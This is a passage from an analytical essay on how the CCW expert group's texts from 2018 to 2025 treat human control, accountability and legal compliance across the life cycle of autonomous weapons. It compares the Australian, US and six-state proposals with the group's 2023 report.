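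None of the three requires human control at any particular stage. The word "control" occurs only once in the eleven principles, in principle (d), which refers to a "responsible chain of human command and control". This chain is the ordinary military hierarchy, under which an army might use a rifle or a loitering munition. Acheson reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross did propose such a requirement in August 2018, arguing that people must maintain control over the programming, development, activation and operation of these weapons.

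Principle (c) is also the only one of the three that the group agreed after Australia's paper, so Australia may have influenced it. But its wording is closer to that of the 2018 conclusions, in which delegations agreed to keep discussing human-machine interaction in "the various phases of the weapons system's life cycle". "Human-machine interaction" was the term in the group's 2018 agenda. The group could have based principle (c) on its own earlier text.

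### Paragraph 23(b) and what remained unsettled

Principle (g) calls for risk mitigation but gives no examples. Paragraph 23(b) of the group's 2019 report lists measures that states can take: rigorous testing and evaluation, legal reviews, interfaces and controls that people can readily understand, training, doctrine and procedures, and rules of engagement that restrict a weapon's use. These measures are optional, but the list has lasted because later drafters could reuse wording that no party had blocked.

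The list closely resembles American practice. Every item has a counterpart in the 2018 US paper, including the requirement that trained operators find the interface "readily understandable". Testing, legal review, training and rules of engagement also appear in Australia's system of control. The closer match with the US paper suggests that the list owes more to the United States than to Australia, though it does not show who proposed it.

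The 2019 chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, sorted the group's results by level of agreement. The United Nations' *Chair’s summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) lists paragraph 23 among those that enjoyed consensus "as worded", while the next paragraph needed further work. The summary then covers points on which the group had reached no consensus, including human control. Many delegations considered meaningful human control necessary for compliance with the law, and some called for direct control "both through design and in use". Others doubted that the term was useful.

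Gjorgjinski also recorded the argument that human judgement must be reasonably close in time to an attack to remain valid. If so, control earlier in a weapon's life, such as a careful legal review two years before a strike, cannot make up for an ill-informed commander. Some delegations replied to demands for real-time supervision that many existing weapons do not allow it, and others noted that there is always a point after which nobody can intervene. Both points are compatible with the argument about timing, because a commander can make a well-informed judgement shortly before launch and still be unable to recall the weapon.

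### Article 36's criticism and the case for agreed ground

Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36 goes through the principles one by one in the group's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (November 2019). He grants that it is useful to affirm that accountability cannot pass to machines, since even opponents of autonomous weapons sometimes write as if it could. For example, they argue that a machine will be unable to apply the proportionality rule, when that rule binds people. But he thinks the life-cycle sentence "adds little" unless states also examine how autonomy may strain the link between responsibility and accountability.

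Moyes distinguishes accountability from responsibility by imagining a commander who is accountable under the chain of command but not "reasonably responsible" for the outcome, because the institution has authorised a system with too much freedom of action. Suppose the munition hits a tractor. The data team followed its instructions, the testers applied the agreed error rate, the lawyers approved the weapon for open country, and the commander chose a road in open country. The army can still hold the commander to account, even though the commander may have had no good reason to expect the mistake, and everyone else can point to a procedure they followed.

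Moyes fears that, over time, militaries may spread both responsibility and accountability so widely "that neither really fall anywhere at all". He sees the British and Australian working papers as steps in that direction, because they absorb the problem of autonomy into a broad system of bureaucratic mechanisms without answering the central questions. In 2018, some delegations had argued that spreading human control across several touchpoints does not dilute responsibility, because accountability applies at each one. That argument holds if an identifiable person answers for each stage and for how the stages fit together. The guiding principles do not require this, so Moyes has the stronger argument on this point.

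Article 36 is less critical of principle (c), which ties human involvement to legal compliance. Moyes infers from its reference to operational context that at least some interaction should occur where people can consider that context. But he adds that "operational context" might mean a specific operation or something as general as use at sea, and he regards the principle as a placeholder for work elsewhere. He finds principle (g) more promising. It is not tied to the treaty duty of legal review, and its loose wording could lead states to assess the cumulative harm from a type of weapon as well as the harm expected from a single attack.

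*Mind the downward spiral* (Acheson, 2018) reports that many delegations had not expected to negotiate principles and realised only on the last day that they would have to agree to them. Acheson also warned that governments can later use such documents to limit discussion. France and Germany had wanted a political declaration on autonomous weapons, and in 2019 they and their partners in the Alliance for Multilateralism presented the eleven principles as one. As Moyes points out, this allowed them to argue that they had delivered the declaration, although the principles had not changed.

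The case for the principles is that they made progress possible in a body that any party can block. The United Nations report of 2018 describes the group's work on them as part of the "building blocks" for what should follow, and their opening paragraph affirms them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one could therefore accept the same text. The group's earlier conclusions had also helped it progress. Those agreed at its first session allowed the chair to focus the 2018 agenda on definitions and human-machine interaction, according to an article from the United Nations (2018).

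Campaigners for a ban also used the report. In *Statement on the Way Forward*, delivered for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in November 2018, Wareham (2018) called it a "substantive outcome" and cited the principle on human responsibility, although the coalition had complained in September that a few states were blocking real progress. The first half of that principle has lasted particularly well. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation later counted the recognition that accountability cannot be transferred to machines among the "major achievements" of a draft final report.

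The principles did not specify what officials, engineers or commanders should do at each stage, and in 2019 delegations were already discussing how to put them into practice. Gjorgjinski's summary for the United Nations mentions one new proposal for a non-binding document that would compile existing international law and identify related good practices. Its model was the Montreux Document of 2008, which does the same for private military and security companies.

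## Good practices at each stage: the six-state principles and the draft articles

In March 2022 Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (2022) offered the expert group *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies*. It was much like the document Gjorgjinski had mentioned, with good practices beside a restatement of existing law. It was written as a statement by all the Convention's parties, who would "affirm" its contents, so the group could have adopted it unchanged. It lists twelve practices across a weapon's life cycle. It omits the central claim of Australia's 2019 paper, that such measures together amount to human control of a weapon, although Australia was a sponsor.

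### Good practices and legal duties

A *good practice* is a way of working that states recommend to one another because it makes lawful or safe results more likely. A government that neglects one may be criticised, but the neglect alone breaks no rule. A *legal duty* binds a government whether or not it finds the practice useful. Both can apply to the same work. A party to Additional Protocol I must review the vehicle-hunting munition imagined earlier, but how much test data its lawyers should see is largely a question of practice. Neglecting a good practice can also lead to a breach of a legal duty. An operator who has missed the training course, and does not know which objects the camera system misidentifies as lorries, is more likely to launch an unlawful attack.

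The six states distinguished legal requirements from good practices mainly through their verbs. They used "must" when restating the law of armed conflict, but wrote that the twelve practices "can strengthen" compliance and accountability and reduce risk. A few paragraphs qualify a "must". Under paragraph 33, for example, states must develop certification procedures for all likely uses of a weapon, but only "where feasible and appropriate".

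In paragraph 36, on implementation, the parties "intend" to apply the principles and practices in their national systems "as appropriate", to share their experience voluntarily, and to keep the document under review. Because this only states an intention, a government that later changed its mind would owe the others an explanation at most. A government could also withhold its experience on grounds of national security or commercial secrecy, so other states might never learn whether it had tested its munition in smoke.

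### Where the life cycle comes in

Paragraph 8(b) has the widest reach, because it applies to the whole document. It calls on states to consider the principles and practices "throughout the life-cycle" of a weapon, for instance when they design, develop, deploy and use it. These examples include use, which the guiding principle on risk assessment had left out, and they do not exclude other stages. But states only have to consider the text, so a ministry could discuss the joint principles at every design meeting for the munition, change nothing, and still do what paragraph 8(b) describes.

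Paragraph 22 concerns accountability. In the 2019 guiding principles, the life-cycle sentence followed a statement about human responsibility for decisions to use weapons. The six states put the life-cycle sentence first and added a statement from the group's 2018 report that humans remain accountable at all times for decisions on the use of force. The addition widens the wording slightly, but both statements concern decisions on use, so paragraph 22 does not settle who is accountable for decisions on design.

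Paragraph 26 places the twelve practices "at various stages" of the life cycle. The six states did not assign any of them to a particular stage or list them in the order a ministry would carry them out. In Australia's system of control, by contrast, the order matters because each control builds on the ones before it.

### Twelve practices beside nine stages

Bracketed notes in the joint principles show which agreed text each borrowed practice comes from. Devitt and Copeland's *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021) lists the titles of all nine stages in Australia's 2019 paper. In the table, a close match means the stage covers the same activity as the practice, according to the stage's title or Sanders's account of it. A partial match means the practice would fit within the stage but differs from it in purpose or scope.

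| Practice in paragraph 26 | Source noted by the six states | Nearest Australian stage | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Legal reviews | 2019 report, paragraph 23(b) | 3. Testing, Evaluation and Review | Close |
| (b) Rigorous testing and evaluation | 2019 report, paragraph 23(b) | 3. Testing, Evaluation and Review | Close |
| (c) Physical and cyber security | Guiding principle (f) | None by name | Gap |
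| (d) Readily understandable interfaces and controls | 2019 report, paragraph 23(b) | 2. Design and Development | Partial |
| (e) Policies, doctrine and procedures | Based on 2019 report, paragraph 23(b) | 1. Legal and Policy Framework | Close |
| (f) Training | 2019 report, paragraph 23(b) | 4. Acceptance, Training and Certification; 7. Pre-deployment Certification and Training | Close |
| (g) Domestic law for holding personnel accountable | None | 1. Legal and Policy Framework | Partial |
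| (h) Rules of engagement | 2019 report, paragraph 23(b) | 8. Strategic and Military Controls for the Use of Force | Close |
| (i) Operations under a responsible command | None | 8. Strategic and Military Controls for the Use of Force | Partial |
| (j) Reports of possible violations | None | 9. After-Action Evaluation | Partial |
| (k) Investigations of possible violations | None | 9. After-Action Evaluation | Partial |
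| (l) Measures against unintended engagements | None | 2. Design and Development; 6. Weapon Use Parameters | Partial |
| No practice | – | 5. Pre-deployment Selection | Gap |

Seven of the twelve practices came from text that the group had already agreed. Six of these together reproduce the whole list in paragraph 23(b) of the 2019 report, a list that resembles American practice more than Australian. The five practices that closely match Australia's stages are all among those six, so the table gives no evidence that Australia contributed anything of its own to the 2022 list. The sponsors added some detail to the borrowed items, such as testing in "realistic operational environments", but the American paper of 2018 had already called for trials under realistic conditions.

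Some of the five practices without a source note are newer than others. The guiding principles already referred to a responsible chain of command, and the 2019 report had listed unintended engagements as a risk. The 2018 touchpoints ended with "post-use assessment", a forerunner of the investigations in (k). Domestic law for holding personnel accountable and the reporting of incidents are the most likely to be additions. Both are part of ordinary military discipline, and an army needs them whatever weapons it uses.

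The two approaches match only partly at the end of the life cycle. In Australia's system, after-action evaluation feeds back into every earlier stage, whatever the outcome of the strike, while practices (j) and (k) apply only to incidents that may involve violations. If the munition hit a tractor, both approaches would lead to an inquiry. If it hit the right lorry for the wrong reason, because the software had learned to recognise sand, no violation would have occurred and there would be nothing to report under the joint principles. An Australian evaluation might still reveal the fault before the next launch.

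None of the twelve practices corresponds to pre-deployment selection. That title suggests choosing a weapon for a particular operation, but a commander could follow every practice in paragraph 26 without asking whether a different weapon would suit the road better. Neither list includes a retirement stage.

### Reviews, modified weapons and risk

Paragraph 29 extends legal review to existing weapons after a modification that "significantly changes the use" of the weapon, a test taken from the group's 2018 report. New software that enabled the munition to attack boats would meet this test. Software that recognised newer lorries might not, because the army would go on using the munition in the same way, even if retraining had made the software more likely to mistake tractors for tanks. The rolling text of December 2025 fits this case better because it refers to changes in how a system identifies,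 selects and engages targets.

Under paragraph 30, reviewers can follow four good practices. They consider whether the weapon is unlawful by its nature, and whether one of the Convention's protocols or another special rule restricts its use. They also base the review on a proper understanding of the weapon's capabilities, limitations and planned uses, and advise on practical measures to help troops use it lawfully.

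This advice could connect the lawyers' work with later stages. For example, the lawyers might approve the munition and recommend a one-hour limit and a course for its operators. Sanders expects commanders will need more detailed rules of engagement for weapons that rely on AI than for other weapons. The joint principles let each state decide whether a commander must follow the lawyers' recommendations.

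The paragraphs on risk begin with paragraph 31, which narrows guiding principle (g) from any weapon to those based on technologies in the area of autonomous weapons. Paragraph 32 lists risks that states must consider during design, development, testing and deployment. The first is civilian casualties, and states should also consider others "as appropriate", such as losing control of the system or terrorists acquiring it. Paragraph 34 adds independent ethics reviews during research and development, where feasible and appropriate.

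Paragraph 35 has the most concrete life-cycle wording in the joint principles. It concerns *unintended engagements*, meaning attacks on civilians, civilian objects or military targets that nobody meant to hit. States can reduce the risk through measures "across the life-cycle" that limit the types of target a system can engage, or the time, area and scale of its use. They can also counter *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. For example, engineers might restrict a munition to one class of armoured vehicle, make it destroy itself after an hour, and design a display that shows the operator how uncertain the software is. The six states gave no earlier source for these measures.

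### Control of the troops and of the weapon's effects

The joint principles never use the phrase "human control", though the word "control" appears several times. Two of those uses are in "command and control", the ordinary military hierarchy. Most of the others concern the weapon and limits on what it does. States are to develop weapons whose effects people can anticipate and control as far as distinction and proportionality require, and paragraph 35 lists ways to "control, limit, or otherwise affect" targets, duration and area.

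One item in paragraph 35 comes closer to the Australian idea, since it covers other measures at any stage that "enhance control or improve decision-making over the use of force". Because of the "or", a measure can qualify without enhancing control. A faster targeting computer, for example, might improve decision-making while leaving its operator with less to do. The item also belongs to a list of measures that states *can* take to avoid unintended engagements. Australia's claim about the combined effect of all nine stages went much further.

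The wording suited the United States, which in 2018 had rejected "human control" as the goal of human-machine interaction, and Australia, which had questioned whether the term was useful. The text lists its sponsors alphabetically and names no lead drafter, so readers cannot tell from it which government proposed which practice.

The joint principles also omit two relevant conclusions of the group's 2019 report. One is that human judgement is essential for these weapons to comply with international law, and the other is that people can exercise responsibility "in various ways across the life-cycle". Both appear a year later in an annex to the sponsors' next proposal.

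### The draft articles, arranged by legal rule

In March 2023 the same six states submitted *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) and issued a revised version on 13 March. It has seven articles and three annexes. The sponsors arranged the articles by rules of international humanitarian law, with a separate article on accountability.

| Article | Subject | Main content | When it applies |
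|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons that nobody could use lawfully | No design for unlawful attacks; testing, legal review and built-in limits | Design and development |
| 2 | General rules on use | Reliance on autonomous functions in good faith and with due diligence | Use |
| 3 | Distinction | Intention to strike military objectives; adequate reliability | Attack |
| 4 | Proportionality | No attack if the commander expects excessive civilian harm | Planning and attack |
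| 5 | Precautions | Changes of time and place, warnings, monitoring, choice of munition | Planning and attack |
| 6 | Accountability | Training, interfaces, rules of engagement, reports, investigations | Mostly before and after an attack |
| 7 | Legal status | No new obligations and no exemptions from existing ones | – |

The term "life cycle" appears only in the annexes, where the sponsors reprinted the guiding principles and compiled the group's agreed conclusions from 2017 to 2022, and not in the seven articles. The articles do include all of the 2022 practices except physical and cyber security, which appears only in the annexes. Testing, legal review and the measures from paragraph 35 moved to Article 1, and eight other practices moved to Article 6.

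The new arrangement makes it clearer who has to do what. Paragraph 26 named no actor for most of its practices, whereas the draft articles address commanders, operators, planners and states. The articles also use stronger wording for several measures, which *can* improve compliance in the joint principles but which states *should* take in the articles.

Starting from a legal rule allowed the sponsors to connect an attack with work done years earlier, without using the phrase "life cycle". Article 4 lists information that a commander should consider, if available, when assessing proportionality. Before launching the munition, the commander would ask how many civilians and military vehicles are likely to be on the road during that hour, and how well the software tells them apart. The commander would also ask how dangerous the warhead is to civilians, how far any precautions reduce that danger,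 and what military benefit the attack would bring. The commander can answer the question about the software only if testers measured its performance and somebody passed on the results.

Articles 2 and 5 also cover the choice of weapon, which the twelve practices left out. Under Article 2, whether a soldier may lawfully rely on an autonomous function can depend on how well the function is expected to perform, what the alternatives are, and how urgent the situation is. A soldier might lawfully rely on the munition's software during a sudden attack but not in a planned ambush. Article 5 says planners may need to consider an autonomous weapon if using one would be a feasible way to spare civilians. This reflects the sponsors' view that such weapons could protect civilians better.

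The losses are mostly at the edges of the life cycle. Article 1 calls for testing and legal review "during development". If the manufacturer retrained the munition's software after delivery, a ministry could argue that development was over. The group's earlier conclusion on reviewing modified weapons appears only in an annex. The draft articles also have no equivalent of paragraph 8(b), which asked states to return to the whole document at every stage.

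The articles also dropped ethics. The joint principles had suggested guidance on the "ethical development and use" of the technology, but Article 6 requires only that guidance be consistent with humanitarian law. The articles therefore have no obvious place for the moral objection that a machine should not choose whom to kill, however accurately it does so.

Article 1 has the strongest wording about an early stage. States "must not" design autonomous weapons to target civilians, to cause harm that would always be disproportionate, or to carry out attacks for which commanders and operators would not be responsible. But under Article 7, the articles create no legal obligations. A ministry that designed such a weapon and never used it would therefore break Article 1 without necessarily breaking any law. The sponsors presented the design rules as a way to prevent unlawful use, which existing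 law already forbids.

### Sponsors, rivals and reception

The joint principles were one of three proposals that delegations discussed from Wednesday to Friday of the March 2022 session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 2*. Another concerned a group document on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. A minority of delegations suggested it was too early for specific proposals. South Korea, which had co-sponsored one of the proposals, said common understanding of autonomous weapons was still at an early stage.

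More competing proposals followed that year. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), an updated guide from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, now includes papers from China, Russia and a group of seven European states, as well as two proposals for binding rules, one of them a draft sixth protocol to the Convention.

Many governments were willing to accept good practices as part of an outcome. In the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), a group of states called for "rules and measures, such as principles, good practices, limitations and constraints". Governments disagreed over whether good practices would be enough. By the end of 2022, the expert group had not adopted the additions in the six-state list. The sponsors' own compilation of the expert group's agreed conclusions includes nothing on domestic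 law for holding personnel accountable or on reporting incidents.

In 2023 states were considering both the draft articles and the proposed sixth protocol, which would bind the states that consented to it. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists fourteen sponsors for the protocol. Most were Latin American, and the others included Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Palestine, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. Argentina, one of the sponsors, later told the UN Secretary-General that the general criterion should be "significant human control" over the critical functions of these weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of Submissions UNSG report on autonomous weapons* (2024), but the draft articles contain no such criterion.

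The six states resubmitted their articles in 2024 with four new sponsors, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists this version as CCW/GGE.1/2024/WP.10. Czechia became the eleventh sponsor in 2025, when the paper appeared as CCW/GGE.1/2025/WP.7. Both versions kept the 2023 title, which includes the phrase "prohibitions and other regulatory measures on the basis of international humanitarian law". The unchanged title suggests that the sponsors still started from legal rules rather than life-cycle stages, although the articles themselves may have changed.

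All five newcomers are eastern members of NATO. The larger western European members of the European Union did not join them. In 2025 France, Germany, Italy, Spain and seven other European states submitted a paper on the "human element", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. It had as many sponsors as the draft articles, and no state sponsored both. States from both groups did cosponsor another 2025 paper, which UNODA lists under Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany and Poland.

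The United States also promoted the articles outside Geneva. In a submission to the Secretary-General, it argued that humanitarian law "already provides the applicable framework" for autonomous weapons, and that states should set out how its rules apply and how to implement them. It presented the draft articles as a way to do this. A 2020 Australian military concept that Devitt and Copeland quote similarly describes the Australian government's earlier papers on legal review and the system of control as an attempt to show that existing law was sufficient. By 2023, the two governments shared this argument as well as a list of practices.

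Campaigners judged governments by whether they would negotiate a treaty, and Stop Killer Robots recorded in 2024 that Australia did not support negotiating one.

A criticism Sanders makes of Australia's system also applies to the six-state list. The system describes how modern militaries already buy and use weapons, so they can comply easily and at little extra cost, but they may also adopt it superficially, without considering what autonomy changes. The sponsors of the joint principles already tested their weapons and trained their troops. Paragraph 26 calls for "rigorous" testing of the munition but does not specify how often the software may misidentify a tractor as a tank before it fails.

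## Legal compliance throughout the life cycle: chairs' texts and reports from 2020 to 2023

In May 2023 the expert group agreed that states must ensure compliance with international law throughout the life cycle of autonomous weapons. The guiding principles of 2019 had linked human responsibility, human-machine interaction and risk assessment to the stages of a weapon's life, but only with the words "should" or "may". In the three years before the 2023 agreement, the group's chairs repeatedly drafted texts that went further than the states would accept.

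| Text | Life-cycle wording | Verb | What it governs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair's paper, September 2020 | The entire life cycle | Descriptive; "should" for control | The guiding principles; human control | Chair's text |
| Chairperson's summary, 2021 | "across the life-cycle" | Can | Human responsibility for use | Chair's text |
| Report, July 2022 | None | Must | Compliance with humanitarian law | Consensus |
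| Chair's draft, 6 May 2023 | None, but names "development, deployment and use" | Must | Adherence to humanitarian law | Chair's text |
| Report, May 2023 | Throughout the life cycle | Must | States' compliance with international law | Consensus |

### Control as a process, responsibility as a possibility

In 2020 the pandemic disrupted the meetings, so the chair, Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, asked states to explain in writing how they put the guiding principles into practice. Twenty-six states, the Non-Aligned Movement and civil society organisations sent 23 papers between them. A chair's paper, dated 15 September in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, then set out what the states' contributions had in common.

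*The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in SIPRI's yearbook, summarises the paper. One of its six common points was that the guiding principles apply throughout a weapon's life cycle. The common view on human control was that it is a means of ensuring compliance with the law, not an end in itself. States should consider it broadly throughout the life cycle, because it is "a process, rather than a single action".

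This is the closest any chair's text of the period came to Australia's system of control. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States all sent comments, and the latter two had spread human involvement over several stages before Australia's 2019 paper. The summary does not attribute the idea to any of them. It also did not establish a consensus, since Russia stayed away from the September meeting. At that meeting, Brazil, Germany and the United States suggested considering the accountability of designers and developers, whereas guiding principle (b) covers only responsibility for decisions on use.

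Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, who chaired the group in 2021, tried to turn such common ground into recommendations for the Convention's five-yearly review conference. Bruun describes the objections in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*. India found the chair's paper too prescriptive on weapon reviews, which it considered a national matter. Most delegations wanted the term "human control", but some, including Canada, Israel and the United States, opposed it. Austria and Cuba were among those that questioned "human responsibility", because it is not a legal term.

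Pecsteen de Buytswerve also proposed a political declaration based on the paper. India, Turkey and the United States replied that it went too far and that any declaration should build on language the group had already agreed. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico thought a declaration that merely repeated the guiding principles would ignore the progress since 2019. The group reached no consensus in December, so the substantive sections became a chairperson's summary.

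The life-cycle sentence in that summary repeats wording from the group's 2019 report. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* (2021) records it as saying that human responsibility "can be exercised in various ways across the life-cycle". The wording on use is stronger, with states required to "ensure" that an operator or commander exercises judgement over the operational context, for instance through constraints on the weapon. Even these elements were only a possible basis for consensus, and UNODA lists a 2021 Russian working paper on the status of a chairperson's summary.

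Life-cycle language can also become stronger when others restate it. According to Bruun, the group had established that some human-machine interaction is needed across the life cycle to ensure compliance. But under guiding principle (c), such interaction *may* take place at *various* stages.

### The 2022 report

Russia invaded Ukraine weeks before the first session of 2022. It called for the session to be postponed, partly because sanctions had prevented some of its experts from flying directly to Geneva. After two days of argument, the new chair, Flávio Soares Damico, made the session informal. He circulated a draft report in July, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions dated 25, 28 and 29 July.

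According to Boulanin, in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, the early draft included possible limits and requirements for both design and use, an explanation of the human control or judgement that compliance requires, and a passage on state responsibility. Many delegations welcomed the attempt at compromise, but Russia, Cuba and to some extent India criticised most of the text and spent much of their time on formalities. Most of the original language was gone by the last day, and Acheson (2022), in *Road to nowhere*, called the result "hollowed out".

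The GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) does not mention the life cycle. Two of its sentences use "must", requiring compliance with humanitarian law from states and from the people responsible for "the planning and conducting of attacks". Governments that opposed new rules could accept both sentences because they restate existing law. The only people they single out are those involved in attacks, and neither sentence mentions design work, such as an engineer's work on the vehicle-hunting munition imagined earlier.

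### May 2023: "must" for compliance, "should" for the measures

Damico tried again in his 6 May 2023 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023), writing that the rules of humanitarian law "must be adhered to in the development, deployment and use" of these weapons. The draft names these three stages but does not use the term "life cycle".

The version that states adopted two weeks later includes the term. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) describes the new sentence as a duty to ensure compliance "throughout the lifecycle" of the weapons. Paragraph 22 of the official French version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rapport du Groupe d'experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023), has "pendant tout le cycle de vie". The new wording covers stages that the draft had not named, such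 as study, modification and retirement.

Delegations could have written this sentence using wording they already had. The phrase "must comply" was already in the 2022 report, and "the entire life cycle" was already in the guiding principles. Delegations did not need Australia's 2019 paper for either phrase, and the sentence does not include that paper's central claim about human control.

A second sentence in paragraph 22 lists measures. When necessary, states *should*, among other things:

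- limit the types of target that the system can engage
- limit how long, over what area and on what scale it operates
- give its human operators appropriate training and instructions

Changing "must" to "should" weakens the provision considerably, and "when necessary" weakens it further because each state judges what is necessary. Acheson (2023), in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, counts "when necessary" among the caveats "that turn commitments into suggestions". Digital Watch's summary omits the phrase and says operators "must" receive training, which overstates what states promised.

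The limits come from the six-state joint principles of 2022 or from the draft articles that followed them. Paragraph 35 of the joint principles covers measures to "control, limit, or otherwise affect" targets, duration and area, and Damico's draft used the same words. The draft also borrowed the phrase about measures that "enhance control or improve decision-making". The reference to training is older and comes from the list of risk measures in the group's 2019 report.

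The group changed the meaning of paragraph 35 as well as its wording. The joint principles applied the life-cycle phrase to measures that states can take against unintended engagements, such as a strike on a tractor that the software mistook for a tank. The 2023 report applies it to states' duty to comply with the law, and the measures serve that wider purpose. A limit on the munition's flight time might now be necessary even if the software never made a mistake, because civilians could arrive on the road after the commander had assessed it. The report does not specify at which stage states should set the limit, so engineers could build it in or a commander could order it on the day.

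### What the chair's draft lost

Damico's draft was already cautious. Its main list began with the odd requirement that development and deployment "must include possible measures, where appropriate". The adopted report still contains much less than the draft did.

| Subject | Chair's draft of 6 May | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Which weapons | Those that identify, select, track and apply force to targets without further human intervention | No description; any future one should allow for new technology |
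| Unlawful weapons | No deployment or use if users cannot anticipate and control the effects as the law requires | No use if the weapon cannot be used lawfully |
| Targets, duration, area, scale | "Must", where appropriate; self-destruction among the examples | "Should", when necessary; no examples |
| Performance | Sufficiently predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable | Nothing |
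| Intervention | Ability to interrupt or disable the system, where feasible | Nothing |
| Accountability | Design that allows attribution of responsibility; training; reports and investigations | Training and instructions only |
| Legal review | Attention to performance, intended use, tasks and targets | The existing duty of review; voluntary exchange of practices |
| Risk | Measures against automation bias and biased software; ethics reviews | Nothing |

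Several of the dropped provisions covered what states should do at particular stages. The draft included proposals that states consider risk assessments during design, development, testing and deployment, and integrate them into research. The adopted report extends compliance to the whole life cycle but contains far less about what this involves in practice. States found a general phrase easier to accept than a list of tasks. Some of the material came back later, such as the measures against both kinds of bias in the rolling text that the GGE on LAWS had before it in December 2025.

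The adopted report does not record who objected to which provision, and few outsiders could observe the end of the talks. According to Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023), observer states, international organisations and civil society were excluded from the meeting on Friday 19 May at Russia's insistence. The talks ended in the early hours of Saturday, although the report gives Friday as the date of adoption.

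ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023) helps explain how the text shrank. Most delegations had supported the requirement for predictable, reliable and explainable systems, but the group left it out. It would probably have survived a vote. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023) complained that all states had eventually accepted a position from "the most regressive States in the room". Consensus tends to produce this result when only some delegations are willing to go without a report. In December 2021 sixteen states, including Austria, Brazil, Germany and South Africa, had already urged that anyone using a veto "should do so responsibly and seldom".

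Still, the rule did not prevent all progress. The 2023 report added a list of measures to the 2022 report's two bare statements about obeying the law, and no party blocked it. The ICRC thought this structure could be the basis for new rules if states made it more specific. It recommended, for example, that they restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and use the weapons only where no civilians are present.

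### Compliance, responsibility and control

*Compliance throughout the life cycle* means, at a minimum, that a state meets the legal obligations that apply to it at each stage of a weapon's life. On a broader reading, it also means doing the early work that will allow the state's forces to meet their obligations later. Compliance is about whether conduct matches the law, responsibility is about who answers for that conduct, and control is about people's ability to direct or limit the weapon and its effects.

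A ministry could make an officer responsible for a munition at every stage and still field it without a legal review. If the state was a party to Additional Protocol I, it would then have breached Article 36, even though responsibility was clear throughout. Control does not guarantee compliance either. An operator with a live picture and a working abort button might deliberately steer a munition into a school bus. An attack could also be lawful without such control, for example if a munition that nobody can recall struck a tank column in an empty desert.

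Paragraph 21(c) of the 2023 report recognises a need to keep control over these weapons in order to respect international law, including the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions. But it refers to "control" rather than "human control", and mentions no stage of the life cycle. The objections that Canada, Israel and the United States raised in 2021 may explain the omission of "human".

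In the chair's 2020 paper, states were to consider human control throughout the life cycle. By 2023, the life-cycle phrase applied to legal compliance instead. Governments that disliked the language of human control could accept this more easily, because a promise to obey the law does not by itself specify what a person has to do.

### Compliance before there is any attack

It is hard to say what such a promise means for an engineer, because the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions concern attacks, and there are no attacks at the design stage. SIPRI (2021) treats the question of when states must respect the law as a separate key issue. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, another SIPRI report (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), examines what the law permits, prohibits and requires in both the development and the use of autonomous weapons.

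Suppose engineers set the munition's matching threshold three years before its first launch. They do not know the road, the hour or the military purpose of any strike, so they cannot weigh expected civilian harm against a concrete military advantage. If the ministry later cancelled the project and scrapped every munition, setting the threshold carelessly would have violated none of the three rules.

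One duty, the legal review of new weapons, clearly does apply during design. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, describes Article 36 as one of the few rules of humanitarian law that apply in peacetime as well as in war. But the 2023 report restates that duty in a separate paragraph, so the life-cycle sentence would add almost nothing if compliance during design meant only legal review.

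Compliance could also rule out designs that nobody could ever use lawfully. The adopted report is weak here because its prohibition applies only to use. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity to prevent the development of weapons that are "unlawful by design". Damico's draft would have extended the prohibition to deployment, but not to development.

Most flawed designs are less extreme, and they are the harder test. As the ICRC (2026) explains, an autonomous weapon strikes when its surroundings match a generalised target profile, so its user cannot determine in advance exactly whom or what it will hit. Engineers write the munition's profile. If that profile matches anything on tracks, the weapon may perform perfectly on a firing range and then hit an excavator beside a road. A commander who knew about the flaw could limit launches to a closed military area, but one who did not might take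 every feasible precaution and still kill the driver. That commander might have obeyed the law on the information available, while the engineers had no specific attack to apply it to.

The fuller reading of compliance addresses this case. It requires engineers and testers to give later users a weapon whose effects those users can foresee and limit, and to tell them where it fails. Paragraph 22 partly supports this reading, because some limits on target types have to be part of the design. A government could reply that the paragraph refers only to states' existing obligations, and that the government had met these once its lawyers approved the munition. Damico's requirement for sufficient predictability and reliability would have made that reply much harder to defend. It also included a way to check both, by assessing how the weapon was likely to perform in the expected circumstances of its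 use.

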